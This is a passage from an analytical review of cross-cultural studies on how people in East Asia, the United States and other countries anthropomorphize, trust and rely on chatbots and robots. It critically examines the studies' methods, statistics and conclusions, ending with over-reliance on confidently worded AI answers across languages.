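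For the second study, the researchers recruited 360 adults in the United States, 314 in China and 310 in Japan, who answered in their native languages. The researchers predicted that both Asian samples would favor humans over chatbots less strongly than the Americans did on expected enjoyment, approval and feeling unnerved. Both samples did so on enjoyment, but only the Chinese sample did on approval. On feeling unnerved, neither sample's preference for humans differed significantly from the Americans'. Setionago's summary, that Chinese and Japanese adults had more positive attitudes to conversations with chatbots, therefore fits China better than Japan.

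Part of this pattern could come from some participants avoiding the ends of the rating scale. They would give friends lower ratings and chatbots higher ones, and so seem to mind chatbots less. But this habit can't reverse which of two options they rate higher, and the Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, while the American participants expected the opposite.

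The researchers excluded anyone who misremembered whether the exchange involved a chatbot. This removed about a third of the Chinese recruits, three in ten of the Japanese and one in ten of the Americans, so the remaining samples may differ in attentiveness as well as culture. The three significant results held when the researchers included these people.

### What the mediation analysis can establish

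Folk and colleagues attribute the cultural differences mainly to anthropomorphism. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which divides the difference between two groups into a part that passes through a third variable and a part that does not:

total difference = direct effect + (a × b).

Here a is how much more the East Asian group anthropomorphizes chatbots than the Western group does, and b is how much expected enjoyment rises with anthropomorphism among people of the same cultural background.

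In the first study, students of East Asian descent anthropomorphized more, but this did not explain a significant part of the difference in expected enjoyment. After seeing the data, the researchers chose a single question from the scale, about whether the average robot has consciousness, and got a significant result. The indirect effect through this belief was 0.06 and the direct effect was 0.49, so the belief accounted for about 11% of the difference.

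The second study was stronger because the researchers planned its main analysis in advance and used a new eight-item scale of how much people anthropomorphize technology. Scores on this scale accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment between Americans and each Asian sample. This remained true when the researchers added animism and exposure to advanced technology to the analysis, though they measured exposure with only one question.

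The analysis could have ruled out anthropomorphism as an explanation for the Asian samples' more positive attitudes. The indirect effect would have been zero if those samples had not anthropomorphized chatbots more, or if people who anthropomorphized more had not looked forward more to talking to one. But a positive indirect effect doesn't show that anthropomorphism causes the attitude. People who already like chatbots may be more willing to attribute a mind to them, or enthusiasm for technology may increase both. The analysis would find an indirect effect in all of these cases, because participants answered every question in one sitting and the link between anthropomorphism and attitude is only a correlation.

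Experiments that vary how human a machine seems can give better evidence of cause and effect. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) showed each of 219 Chinese and 180 American participants one of two videos of the same robot. The robot stood still and spoke without emotion in one video, and gestured, nodded and expressed strong feelings in the other. The livelier behavior raised ratings of how human the robot seemed by about 0.7 points among the Chinese participants and 0.6 among the Americans on a seven-point scale. In both countries it also made the robot seem warmer and more competent, and participants who saw these qualities in it felt closer to it.

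Chinese participants rated the robot as more humanlike than American participants did, by about 0.4 points in one video and 0.5 in the other. The robot's manner affected these ratings somewhat more than the participant's country did. Chinese participants also found the robot warmer, but no more competent. If that holds for chatbots, a Chinese user might feel closer to one than an American does without trusting its answers any more. Li and colleagues attribute the higher human-likeness ratings to Chinese animism, but they did not measure animism.

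### Whether animism is the cause

Folk and colleagues measured animism, and their results fit poorly with the view that it explains the difference in attitudes. In their first study, Canadian students of East Asian and European descent differed in their attitudes to chatbots but not significantly in animism. In the second, the Chinese and Japanese samples were both more animist than the American one, but the Chinese participants were more animist than the Japanese and more inclined to anthropomorphize. An explanation that relies heavily on Shinto would lead us to expect higher scores among the Japanese participants.

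Ikari and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,979 Japanese and 1,802 American adults. Participants rated how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot in 13 short scenarios, such as one in which a person keeps firing a pellet gun at it. Japanese participants found this moderately less acceptable (d = 0.54). But the two groups did not differ significantly in animistic habits, anthropomorphism or exposure to robots, so neither animism nor exposure, as measured, can explain the gap.

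The researchers conclude that the main driver is anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the center and purpose of the world, which was stronger in the United States. This conclusion keeps the part of the religious explanation about Western ideas of humans and drops the part about Asian ideas of objects. However, the researchers left out the part of the animism questionnaire about divinity in nature because it was so closely tied to Shinto, and the two countries may well differ on that belief. They also did not ask about harm to humans, so Japanese participants might simply be stricter about harm in general.

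Within Japan, people with stronger animist beliefs objected more to the mistreatment of robots. In the United States, the association was weak and negative. Animism may therefore help explain why some Japanese people care more about robots than others, even if it doesn't explain why Japan differs from the United States.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, asked whether anthropomorphism has the same structure in different countries. They recruited 99 people from South Korea, 54 from Japan, 81 from Germany and 79 from the United States, and showed them scenes of iCub, a childlike robot, in everyday situations. Participants rated how well a mechanical description (the robot is scanning its surroundings) and a mental one (it is interested in the objects) fitted each scene. They also moved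 a slider between the outlines of a robot and a human to show how human the robot's action seemed.

The East Asian participants were more animist, but region accounted for only about 1% of the variation between individuals. The regions differed more in how animist beliefs related to views of the robot. Western participants with stronger animist beliefs placed the robot closer to the human outline. East Asian participants with stronger animist beliefs did not, but they were more inclined to describe it in mental terms. The researchers' model explained 13% of the variation in slider ratings in the West and 0.2% in East Asia. For mental descriptions, it explained 3.5% in the West and 12% in East Asia.

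Spatola and colleagues infer that when asked whether a robot has a mind, Westerners take the question to mean something like "how human is it?", while East Asians take it to mean something like "can it think and feel?" If so, questionnaires about anthropomorphism may lack measurement invariance. However, Koreans made up about two-thirds of the East Asian group, so the result is weak evidence about Japan in particular.

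### From warmth to trust

The studies of companionship and mistreatment don't show whether people believe what a chatbot tells them. *Bridging the trust gap* (Gupta and Chauhan, 2026) combined the results of 40 publications on chatbots and found that the link between anthropomorphism and trust was stronger in Eastern cultures and weaker in more individualist ones. If the link is causal, making a chatbot seem more human would increase trust more in East Asia. But the publications reported correlations, so trusting a chatbot may instead make people there more inclined to describe it in human terms.

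For *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (2026), Zhang, Jing and Gu asked 289 Chinese and 288 American adults to rate AI and people on a scale from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 5 (very trustworthy). The table gives the averages.

| Whom or what participants rated | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 3.21 | 3.21 |
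| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |
| AI with a body, such as robots | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| AI without a body, such as chatbots | 3.87 | 3.26 |

Participants in both China and the United States trusted AI less than close friends and family but more than strangers. Chinese participants trusted AI without a body clearly more than ordinary friends, while Americans trusted the two about equally. Chinese participants rated AI about 0.6 points higher than Americans did, but the two groups rated people nearly the same. If Chinese participants had a general habit of giving high ratings, they would have rated people higher too, so this is some of the better evidence that Chinese participants in such studies actually trust AI more.

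In both countries, people who trusted others more also trusted AI slightly more. This counts against the idea that people turn to AI because they distrust those around them, although the researchers did not ask about trust in clinics, courts or other institutions.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that Chinese people judge AI with a body much as they judge a person, while Americans judge all AI as a tool. They base this partly on a four-question scale of general willingness to trust. The scale's reliability, which measures how closely answers to its questions correlate, was 0.72 in China but only 0.26 in the United States, well below the common minimum of 0.7. The instructions also blurred the distinction between the two kinds of AI by listing smart speakers as AI with a body and Tmall Genie, a Chinese smart speaker, as AI without one.

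Zhang and colleagues asked about AI in the abstract, whereas Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's style in *AI chatbots in mental Health*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* that the team showed 394 Americans and 401 Chinese people simulated conversations in which someone asked ChatGPT about anxiety or depression. The conversations differed in whether the replies included emojis, whether the person shared painful feelings or asked practical questions, and whether there was one exchange or several.

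Americans rated the information as worse when it came with emojis. When the person in the transcript was sharing painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use the chatbot themselves. Longer conversations raised Americans' ratings on every measure. Chinese participants gave higher ratings, which did not change with any of the three features.

Ignoring emojis may be sensible rather than a sign of uncritical trust, because emojis don't make advice wrong. A test of over-trust would have to include some bad advice. Many Chinese participants also gave the highest possible ratings, so their ratings could not rise any further. The Chinese replies were translations from English, because ChatGPT wrote longer answers in Chinese and the researchers wanted the two versions to match. Chinese participants therefore did not see the replies a Chinese user would normally get.

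### Imagined users and stand-in countries

Participants in the studies by Folk, Lee and their colleagues judged conversations that they imagined or that someone else appeared to have had. Folk and colleagues chose this design because ChatGPT is not available in China, and because a chatbot that speaks worse Japanese than English would make Japanese participants seem harder to please. But people often misjudge how much they will enjoy something, so Chinese participants might expect to enjoy a chatbot more than Americans do, but not enjoy it more than Americans when they use it.

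Research on chatbot users finds more similarity. Scherr, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the use of AI chatbots as context alignment*, surveyed 5,096 users in mainland China, Hong Kong, Japan, Germany and the United States. They asked what people felt a chatbot offered them, such as anonymity, easy access, emotional help or translation, and where they used it. The same perceived benefits predicted use in all five places. The sample did not include people who had never tried a chatbot, and cultures may differ most among them.

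Attitudes to robots are also an imperfect proxy for attitudes to chatbots. People may like or fear a robot because of its face, size or movement, which a text chatbot lacks. Ikari and colleagues showed participants pictures of three humanoid robots before asking about mistreatment. One example was firing a pellet gun at a robot, which can't be done to a chatbot.

The labels "East" and "West" are no more precise. Folk and colleagues found significant differences between China and Japan in expected enjoyment and in approval. Scherr and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 150,000 conversations with SimSimi, a social chatbot, in which the "Eastern" countries were Indonesia, India, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. None of these countries appears in the comparisons of China, Japan and South Korea. Two have Muslim majorities, so a theory about Shinto and Buddhism could hardly apply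 to all five.

The "Western" category also includes groups with different attitudes. Xu, Ge and colleagues found in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* that Chinese respondents considered it less important to control AI, and more important to connect with it, than European Americans did. African Americans resembled both groups. Neither a US average nor a sample of students of European descent would show this difference among Americans.

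The most direct challenge to the animism explanation comes from live conversations with a real chatbot in ten countries. Afterwards, participants in Japan and South Korea gave the chatbot low ratings for human-likeness.

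## Experiments with live chatbot conversations in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 3,500 people chatted with a real chatbot before judging it. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote in each country's national language. The first experiment compared how human it seemed to people in ten countries. In the second, the researchers varied how human the chatbot acted and measured whether people trusted it more when it acted more human. On average they did not, although the researchers report that Brazilians and Japanese reacted in opposite ways.

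### Five minutes of talk about food

For the first experiment, which ran from August to October 2024, the researchers recruited 200 people in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Brazil. Participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, chatted for four to five minutes about everyday matters such as favorite foods and cooking mishaps. The researchers chose harmless subjects for ethical reasons and because people everywhere talk about them. They instructed the chatbot not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions.

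Participants then rated the chatbot on ten traits, using five-point scales. On the scale from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike", 68% chose one of the two humanlike answers and 25% chose one of the two machine-like ones. More participants rated it as intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) and conscious (75%).

The average rating for human-likeness was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers divided the countries into these two groups after looking at the averages, which tends to exaggerate a gap. Even if views did not differ by country, the top six averages would exceed the bottom four by about 0.2 points by chance. The actual gap of 0.69 is much larger, so people in the two groups do answer differently.

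This division also separates emerging from advanced economies, and the Melbourne survey found a similar gap in trust between those two groups. The groups differ in income, schooling and perhaps how people use rating scales, and ten countries are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot seemed more human in countries that are culturally further from the United States. The correlation was 0.52, but with only ten countries a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in eight (p = 0.127). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent.

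Heavy and light users of AI gave similar ratings for human-likeness, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that people see a chatbot as human because it is new to them.

### What people noticed

The researchers also asked participants to describe, in their own words, what had made them feel they were or were not talking to a human. Participants most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot understood the user's perspective (24%), its response speed (23%) and its authenticity (18%). Fewer than 0.5%, or at most five people, mentioned ideas such as consciousness or a soul. This gives reason to doubt that three-quarters of people really believed a program chatting about recipes was conscious.

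Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people judge a chatbot's human-likeness by how it converses, and much less by whether it might have a mind. The answers support the first claim better than the second, because people may mention what they noticed and leave out what they inferred from it. Someone who thought the chatbot was conscious might mention only its quick replies. Still, people who firmly believed this would probably have brought it up more often. Many of the 75% may have meant only that the chatbot seemed alert and responsive, particularly in languages where the word for "conscious" has that milder sense.

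The percentages are also rough. A Gemini model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and two of the researchers labeled 100 people's answers by hand to check it. Their agreement averaged 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's accuracy score against their combined labels was 0.53 out of 1. Errors of this size could easily change the order of the common categories, but the model is unlikely to have missed hundreds of people who talked about souls.

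The near-absence of spiritual language is only weak evidence against mystification, because a chat about cooking gives people little reason to wonder whether a higher power is speaking to them.

### Making a chatbot act more human

The second experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two sets of features, setting each to low or high.

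| Set of features | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Design characteristics | Robot emoji, quick and regular replies, neutral tone | Human emoji and a local first name, pauses, replies of varying length, slang and emojis |
| Conversational sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks friendly follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

Combining the two gives four versions of the chatbot, and each participant talked to one of them. About 600 people used each version, or 100 in each country.

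Compared with the version that was low on both, the human design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.21 points and the sociable manner alone raised them by 0.18. Together they raised ratings by 0.386, almost exactly the sum, so neither made the other more effective. These changes did not affect how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

The combined effect is a little over half the 0.69-point gap between the two groups of countries in the first experiment. In Li and colleagues' robot study, by contrast, manner mattered slightly more than country.

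The combined effect of the changes on human-likeness was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. These results don't establish the claim in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' introduction that the changes reliably increased human-likeness in all the countries they tested.

The results don't show that the effect was missing in Egypt, India and Japan either, because the samples were too small. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be at least about

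(1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/n),

where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the number of people in each group. With a standard deviation of about 1.2 and 100 people per group, this comes to 0.47 points, which is more than the average effect the researchers found. If the true effect were 0.386 in every country, each country would have only about a 63% chance of a significant result. In that case, three or fewer of the six countries would reach significance about 40% of the time.

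Ratings in Egypt and India may also have had little room to rise, because people in both countries had already rated the chatbot highly in the first experiment. If 40% of a group would give the top rating to any version, the other 60% would have to raise their ratings by 0.64 points on average to lift the group's average by 0.386. This can't explain the result in Japan, where ratings had been low.

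### What the trust game measures

To measure trust through behavior, the researchers had participants play a trust game, a standard experiment in economics, with the chatbot. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the chatbot then decided how much to give back. A participant who sends x points and gets y back finishes with

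100 − x + y.

A participant who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the chatbot receives 180. The participant finishes with 130 points if the chatbot returns half and 40 if it returns nothing. Sending points therefore increases the participant's total only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives.

Participants sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Each group had about 600 people, enough for an equivalence test to rule out an average effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Participants' ratings of how much they trusted the chatbot did not rise significantly overall either.

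This is good evidence that these particular changes had almost no average effect on trust in the game. It is weaker evidence about anthropomorphism in general, because the changes made the chatbot seem only 0.386 points more human. If each extra point of human-likeness raised trust by a quarter of a standard deviation, a substantial effect, the experiment would have produced a rise of just under 0.1 standard deviations (0.386 × 0.25), which the data can barely rule out. People might still trust a chatbot noticeably more if it seemed two points more human.

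The game also measures an unusual kind of trust, because the researchers told participants that the chatbot was motivated to maximize its own points. Such a player has no reason to return any points in a game played once, so participants who believed this description should have sent nothing. Those who sent points anyway may have hoped for generosity or enjoyed a gamble. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants expected AI to be less trustworthy and cooperative than people, which explained why they risked less on an AI partner in a similar game. But a person can expect a chatbot to keep the money and still believe what it says about the safe temperature for cooking chicken. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), Everett, Claessens and colleagues argue that trust in AI "is not one thing" and varies with the system,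 the person and the situation.

The game could in principle reveal over-trust, since people sent too much if the chatbot usually returned less than they sent. Detecting this would require comparing the points people sent with the points they got back, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust only by the number of points sent.

They suggest that the chatbot seemed no more competent and no more likely to share the user's goals, and that this is why trust did not rise. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. They had 58 people in Los Angeles, most of them young, talk to versions of a Gemini chatbot that differed in warmth and competence. On seven-point scales, moving from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points and had no clear effect on human-likeness. Moving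 from the coldest to the warmest raised human-likeness by 1.3 points and trust by 0.6. Warmth may therefore raise trust somewhat without any gain in competence, at least when people can compare several versions, whereas each participant in the ten-country research talked to only one.

The more humanlike chatbot did get people to write more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's longer messages, which drew longer replies. Because the conversations were fixed at four to five minutes, the result doesn't show that people would have kept talking for longer.

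### Brazil and Japan

The researchers argue that these averages hide opposite reactions in different cultures. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more willing to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a potential friend and, by their own account, more trusting. In Japan, people who talked to the version with the human design but without the sociable manner gave lower ratings on all three measures than people who talked to the least humanlike version.

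These results come from 108 estimates, which compare three chatbot versions with the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries (3 × 6 × 6). If the design had no effect on anyone anywhere, about five estimates would still pass the usual test of significance (p < 0.05), some positive and some negative. A researcher looking through the results would probably find at least one country where people seemed to like humanlike chatbots and another where people seemed to dislike them.

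Several outcomes moved together within Brazil and within Japan, but this is less convincing than it sounds because someone who enjoys a chat is likely to give high ratings for trust, friendship and future use alike. A few more cheerful people in one group can therefore shift all three. Every comparison within a country also uses the same group of about 100 people who talked to the least humanlike version. If that group happened to be unusually easy to please in Japan, up to 18 of the 108 estimates would look worse than they should.

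Showing that an effect differs between two countries also takes more data than finding it in one. With 100 people per group, the effects in Brazil and Japan would have to differ by about 0.67 points, on a scale like the one for human-likeness, for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call their country analyses exploratory. They wrote their plan for the second experiment in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem, so outsiders can't confirm what they intended to test. They also excluded 1,212 participants, a third of the total, mostly for failing attention checks.

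The Japanese result could still be real, plausibly because the humanlike design included slang and an informal tone. Japanese grammar marks politeness, and casual speech from a stranger can sound rude, especially if nothing else about the stranger is warm. Researchers could test this by giving a few hundred Japanese people the same chatbot in polite and casual Japanese. If the casual version did worse, that would suggest the result reflects manners rather than how Japanese people feel toward humanlike machines.

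### Low ratings in Japan and South Korea

Japanese and South Korean participants rated the chatbot as less human than people did in largely Christian Brazil and Mexico or in mostly Muslim Egypt and Indonesia. If animist traditions made people readier to see a mind in a machine, Japan should have been near the top of the ten countries. The results for Brazil and Mexico fit this theory just as poorly, because Christian traditions are supposed to have the opposite effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention the Buddhist funerals for robot dogs as a sign of a worldview that blurs the line between living and artificial beings, but their Japanese participants showed little evidence of it.

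The best defense of the animism explanation is that "humanlike" is the wrong word to ask about. Among Spatola and colleagues' East Asian participants, animist beliefs were associated with describing a robot in mental terms but not with seeing it as closer to a human. A Japanese participant might feel that a chatbot has something like a spirit and still call it machine-like. The ten traits in the ten-country research included having a soul and being conscious. The researchers also recorded each person's religion and have published their data, so anyone could check whether religious people in Japan gave higher ratings on those two traits.

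The results from India and Indonesia weaken a second possible defense, that the chatbot wrote poor Japanese and Korean. People in those two countries found the chatbot very human, though GPT-4o is unlikely to have written much better Hindi or Indonesian.

People may also treat machines in ways that don't show in their ratings. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play one of two games with either a person or an artificial agent, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In one game, the first player could take 30 points for each side or leave the decision to the second player, who could give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The first player gets more points on average by trusting the second if the chance of a fair response is above 3 in 7, or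 about 43%.

Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. Americans also felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine, while Japanese participants felt much the same about exploiting either. This fits the earlier finding that Japanese people object more than Americans to the mistreatment of robots. The results suggest that Japanese people may apply norms of fairness to machines without thinking that they resemble people. However, participants did not talk to the agent, and the researchers had told them that its developers wanted it to reason like a human. The Japanese participants also played the games in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

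Karpus and colleagues also cite a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and South Korea had more contact with robots than people in Western countries but viewed them less positively. If familiarity lowers expectations, as Bartneck and colleagues suggested, it could also explain low ratings of a chatbot, provided that experience with robots carries over to programs that only write text.

The ten countries did not include China, because OpenAI restricts access to its models there. Chinese participants had been the warmest toward chatbots in the comparisons of East Asia and the West, so the low ratings in Japan and South Korea don't contradict those findings. But those ratings make it harder to explain Chinese warmth by a religious heritage that all three countries supposedly share.

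### A partial replication

The closest thing to a replication, *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), found different results for the two main claims. In the study, 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria read and rated conversations between a user and a chatbot, with both sides written by a language model. In most of the conversations the chatbot behaved like a companion in some way, for example by describing its feelings, mentioning a sister or calling the user "my darling".

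Indians and Nigerians reported more trust in the chatbots than Americans did, and Nigerians also found them more humanlike. All the participants drew from the same pool of English conversations, so the chatbots can't have behaved better in some countries than in others. This supports the idea that people in different countries judge the same chatbot differently, though differences in how they use rating scales could explain part of the gap.

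The researchers found no significant differences between the four countries in how people reacted to companionlike behavior. It slightly lowered ratings of trust and even of human-likeness in all four. People may dislike reading a machine's endearments to somebody else more than receiving them, so the result may not hold for users. It also doesn't directly contradict the contrast between Brazil and Japan, because neither country took part. But it doesn't support the broader claim that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture.

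The replication is not fully independent, because Díaz worked on both projects. Google, which sells chatbots, employed most of the researchers on the ten-country paper, and all three researchers on *CompanionSim* had ties to the company. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say their results challenge the view that humanlike design is inherently risky, a conclusion that would suit Google. They state that the company had no role in the study's design, analysis or decision to publish. Their data and code are public, so other researchers can rerun the analysis.

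### Longer use, voice and higher stakes

A five-minute chat may be too short to show some of the effects that worry people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model internally to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

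In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Over the month, people grew sadder about conversations ending, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also raised belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points after four weeks, but had no significant effect after a single conversation. Ratings of consciousness may therefore have stayed unchanged in the ten-country research because people talked to the chatbot so briefly.

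Participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, which is consistent with Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' conclusion that a warmer manner does not affect judgments of competence. But they reported relying on these versions slightly more (2.7 points), where reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on its advice. The topic of conversation mattered more. People who talked about personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who talked about politics, and the difference grew over the month. Talking about food might produce less reliance than either topic.

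Voice could also change the results. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reviews evidence that synthetic speech seems more like a person than text does, even when listeners know it is artificial, and that spoken replies can persuade people more than the same words in writing. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarizes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which emotional dependence on the chatbot varied with whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start also became more dependent on it. If that holds across countries, the same product could lead to more dependence where initial trust is higher, but nobody appears to have run such a trial in several countries.

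Age may matter as much as nationality. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared text with text plus speech among 1,530 American adults and found that the youngest group, aged 18 to 26, differed from older generations. In the ten-country research, ratings of human-likeness rose with age until about 48 and then fell. Countries with different age profiles could therefore have different average ratings even if people of the same age saw chatbots the same way.

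Chatbots today are friendlier and much more capable than GPT-4o was in 2024. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior and found that scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. If trust depends mainly on competence, greater capability has probably raised it more than any change of tone, and part of that increase would be justified.

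Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply when people want medical or financial advice or are in a crisis. Over-trust does the most damage in these situations.

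## How expressions of certainty and doubt are read in different languages

People who ask a chatbot a medical question often can't easily check the answer, so they look for signs of certainty or doubt in it. In English, an answer that opens with "I'm not sure, but" makes readers more careful. Customs about how sure a speaker should sound vary by language, and a phrase that warns an English reader may simply be polite in Japanese. The most direct evidence that this difference affects reliance comes from bilingual people, who relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English.

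### Doubt in English

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how expressions of doubt affected 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but"). In another, half began with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but").

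| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt lowered agreement and raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. But the two kinds did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so it is unclear whether saying "I" makes the difference.

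The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so doubt did not indicate which ones were wrong. Doubt seems to have helped by making people more cautious. In the first-person group, participants got 52% of questions right when the AI gave a wrong answer with doubt and 44% when it gave one without. When the AI's answer was correct, doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%. Expressing doubt did not make the system seem more human.

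Kim and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other languages, and grammar is one reason. Japanese speakers usually leave out the word for "I", so *da to omou*, the everyday equivalent of "I think it's", contains no pronoun. A contrast between personal and impersonal doubt that is obvious in English may be barely noticeable in Japanese.

### How sure speakers usually sound

Epistemic markers, the phrases that show how sure a speaker is, range from weak ("it could be") to strong ("it must be"). According to linguistic research reviewed in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, English and French speakers mostly use moderate markers, such as "I'm pretty sure" and "I believe", while Japanese speakers routinely use weak ones, and German and Mandarin speakers use more strong ones.

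Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou tested whether language models follow these habits. They gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 in all five languages. Each prompt included ten sample answers, half of them sure and half unsure, so that the model would add a marker of certainty or doubt to its own answer. They ran every question three times with different samples. Three people per language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded on a seven-point scale. The researchers grouped the ratings as weak, moderate or strong and used them to train programs that labeled Llama's answers.

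GPT-4o largely followed the habits of human speakers. Among its answers that included a marker of certainty or doubt, 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin used a strong marker, while 59% in Japanese used a weak one.

The ratings also show that literal translation can fail to preserve certainty. English raters judged "It is likely" to be moderate, but German raters judged *Es ist wahrscheinlich*, the dictionary equivalent, to be weak. The counterparts of "I think it is" were rated moderate in French and German but weak in Japanese. Some of these differences could come from how people in each country use rating scales. Raters of the same language also often disagreed, with agreement ranging from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

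### The same people in two languages

Rathi and colleagues then recruited 45 speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models hardly ever produced weak markers in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", was followed by the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer. Participants chose either to use the AI's response or to look the answer up themselves later.

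Participants could not see the answer, so they could not judge whether it looked right. Because each person took part in both languages, a generally trusting or suspicious attitude to AI can't explain a difference between that person's choices in English and Japanese.

Participants relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, whatever the strength of the marker. In French they reacted to markers much as they did in English, and in German they relied somewhat less on answers with strong markers. Rathi and colleagues conclude that people discount Japanese hedges. If nearly everyone says "I think" out of habit, the phrase signals little doubt. The same habit could also explain the higher reliance on strong markers, since a speaker who departs from it to sound certain may seem especially sure.

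This is consistent with language conventions affecting reliance, but the experiment did not test whether rewording the answers to sound equally certain would remove the difference.

In surveys, by contrast, people in Japan report some of the lowest trust in AI in the world. Bilingual people who take part in online research may not be typical of Japan, but people can evidently rely heavily on AI in a language whose speakers say they are wary of it.

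### Relying on confident errors

Rathi and colleagues used these reliance rates to calculate the risk of over-reliance in each language:

over-reliance risk = P(person relies | strong marker) × P(answer is wrong | strong marker).

The last term is the model's rate of overconfidence. The table gives all figures as percentages.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strongly worded answers | 66.34 | 54.54 | 61.90 | 78.91 |
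| GPT-4o: overconfidence | 11.26 | 15.97 | 15.42 | 14.85 |
| GPT-4o: over-reliance risk | 7.47 | 8.71 | 9.55 | 11.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B: overconfidence | 35.63 | 42.83 | 66.39 | 53.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B: over-reliance risk | 23.64 | 23.36 | 41.10 | 41.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: overconfidence | 37.98 | 62.68 | 76.79 | 69.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: over-reliance risk | 25.20 | 34.19 | 47.53 | 54.95 |

Out of 100 strongly worded answers from GPT-4o in English, about 11 are wrong and people rely on about 7 of those, a risk of 7.47% (66.34% × 11.26%). In Japanese, about 15 are wrong and people rely on about 12 of those, a risk of 11.72% (78.91% × 14.85%).

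The Japanese risk is 1.57 times the English one, partly because readers rely more and partly because the model makes more confident errors. If people relied on Japanese answers only as often as on English ones, the risk in Japanese would be 9.85%. If instead the model's strongly worded answers were wrong only as often as in English, it would be 8.89%. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so they can divide the gap between the two causes:

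ln(11.72 / 7.47) = ln(78.91 / 66.34) + ln(14.85 / 11.26)

0.45 ≈ 0.17 + 0.28.

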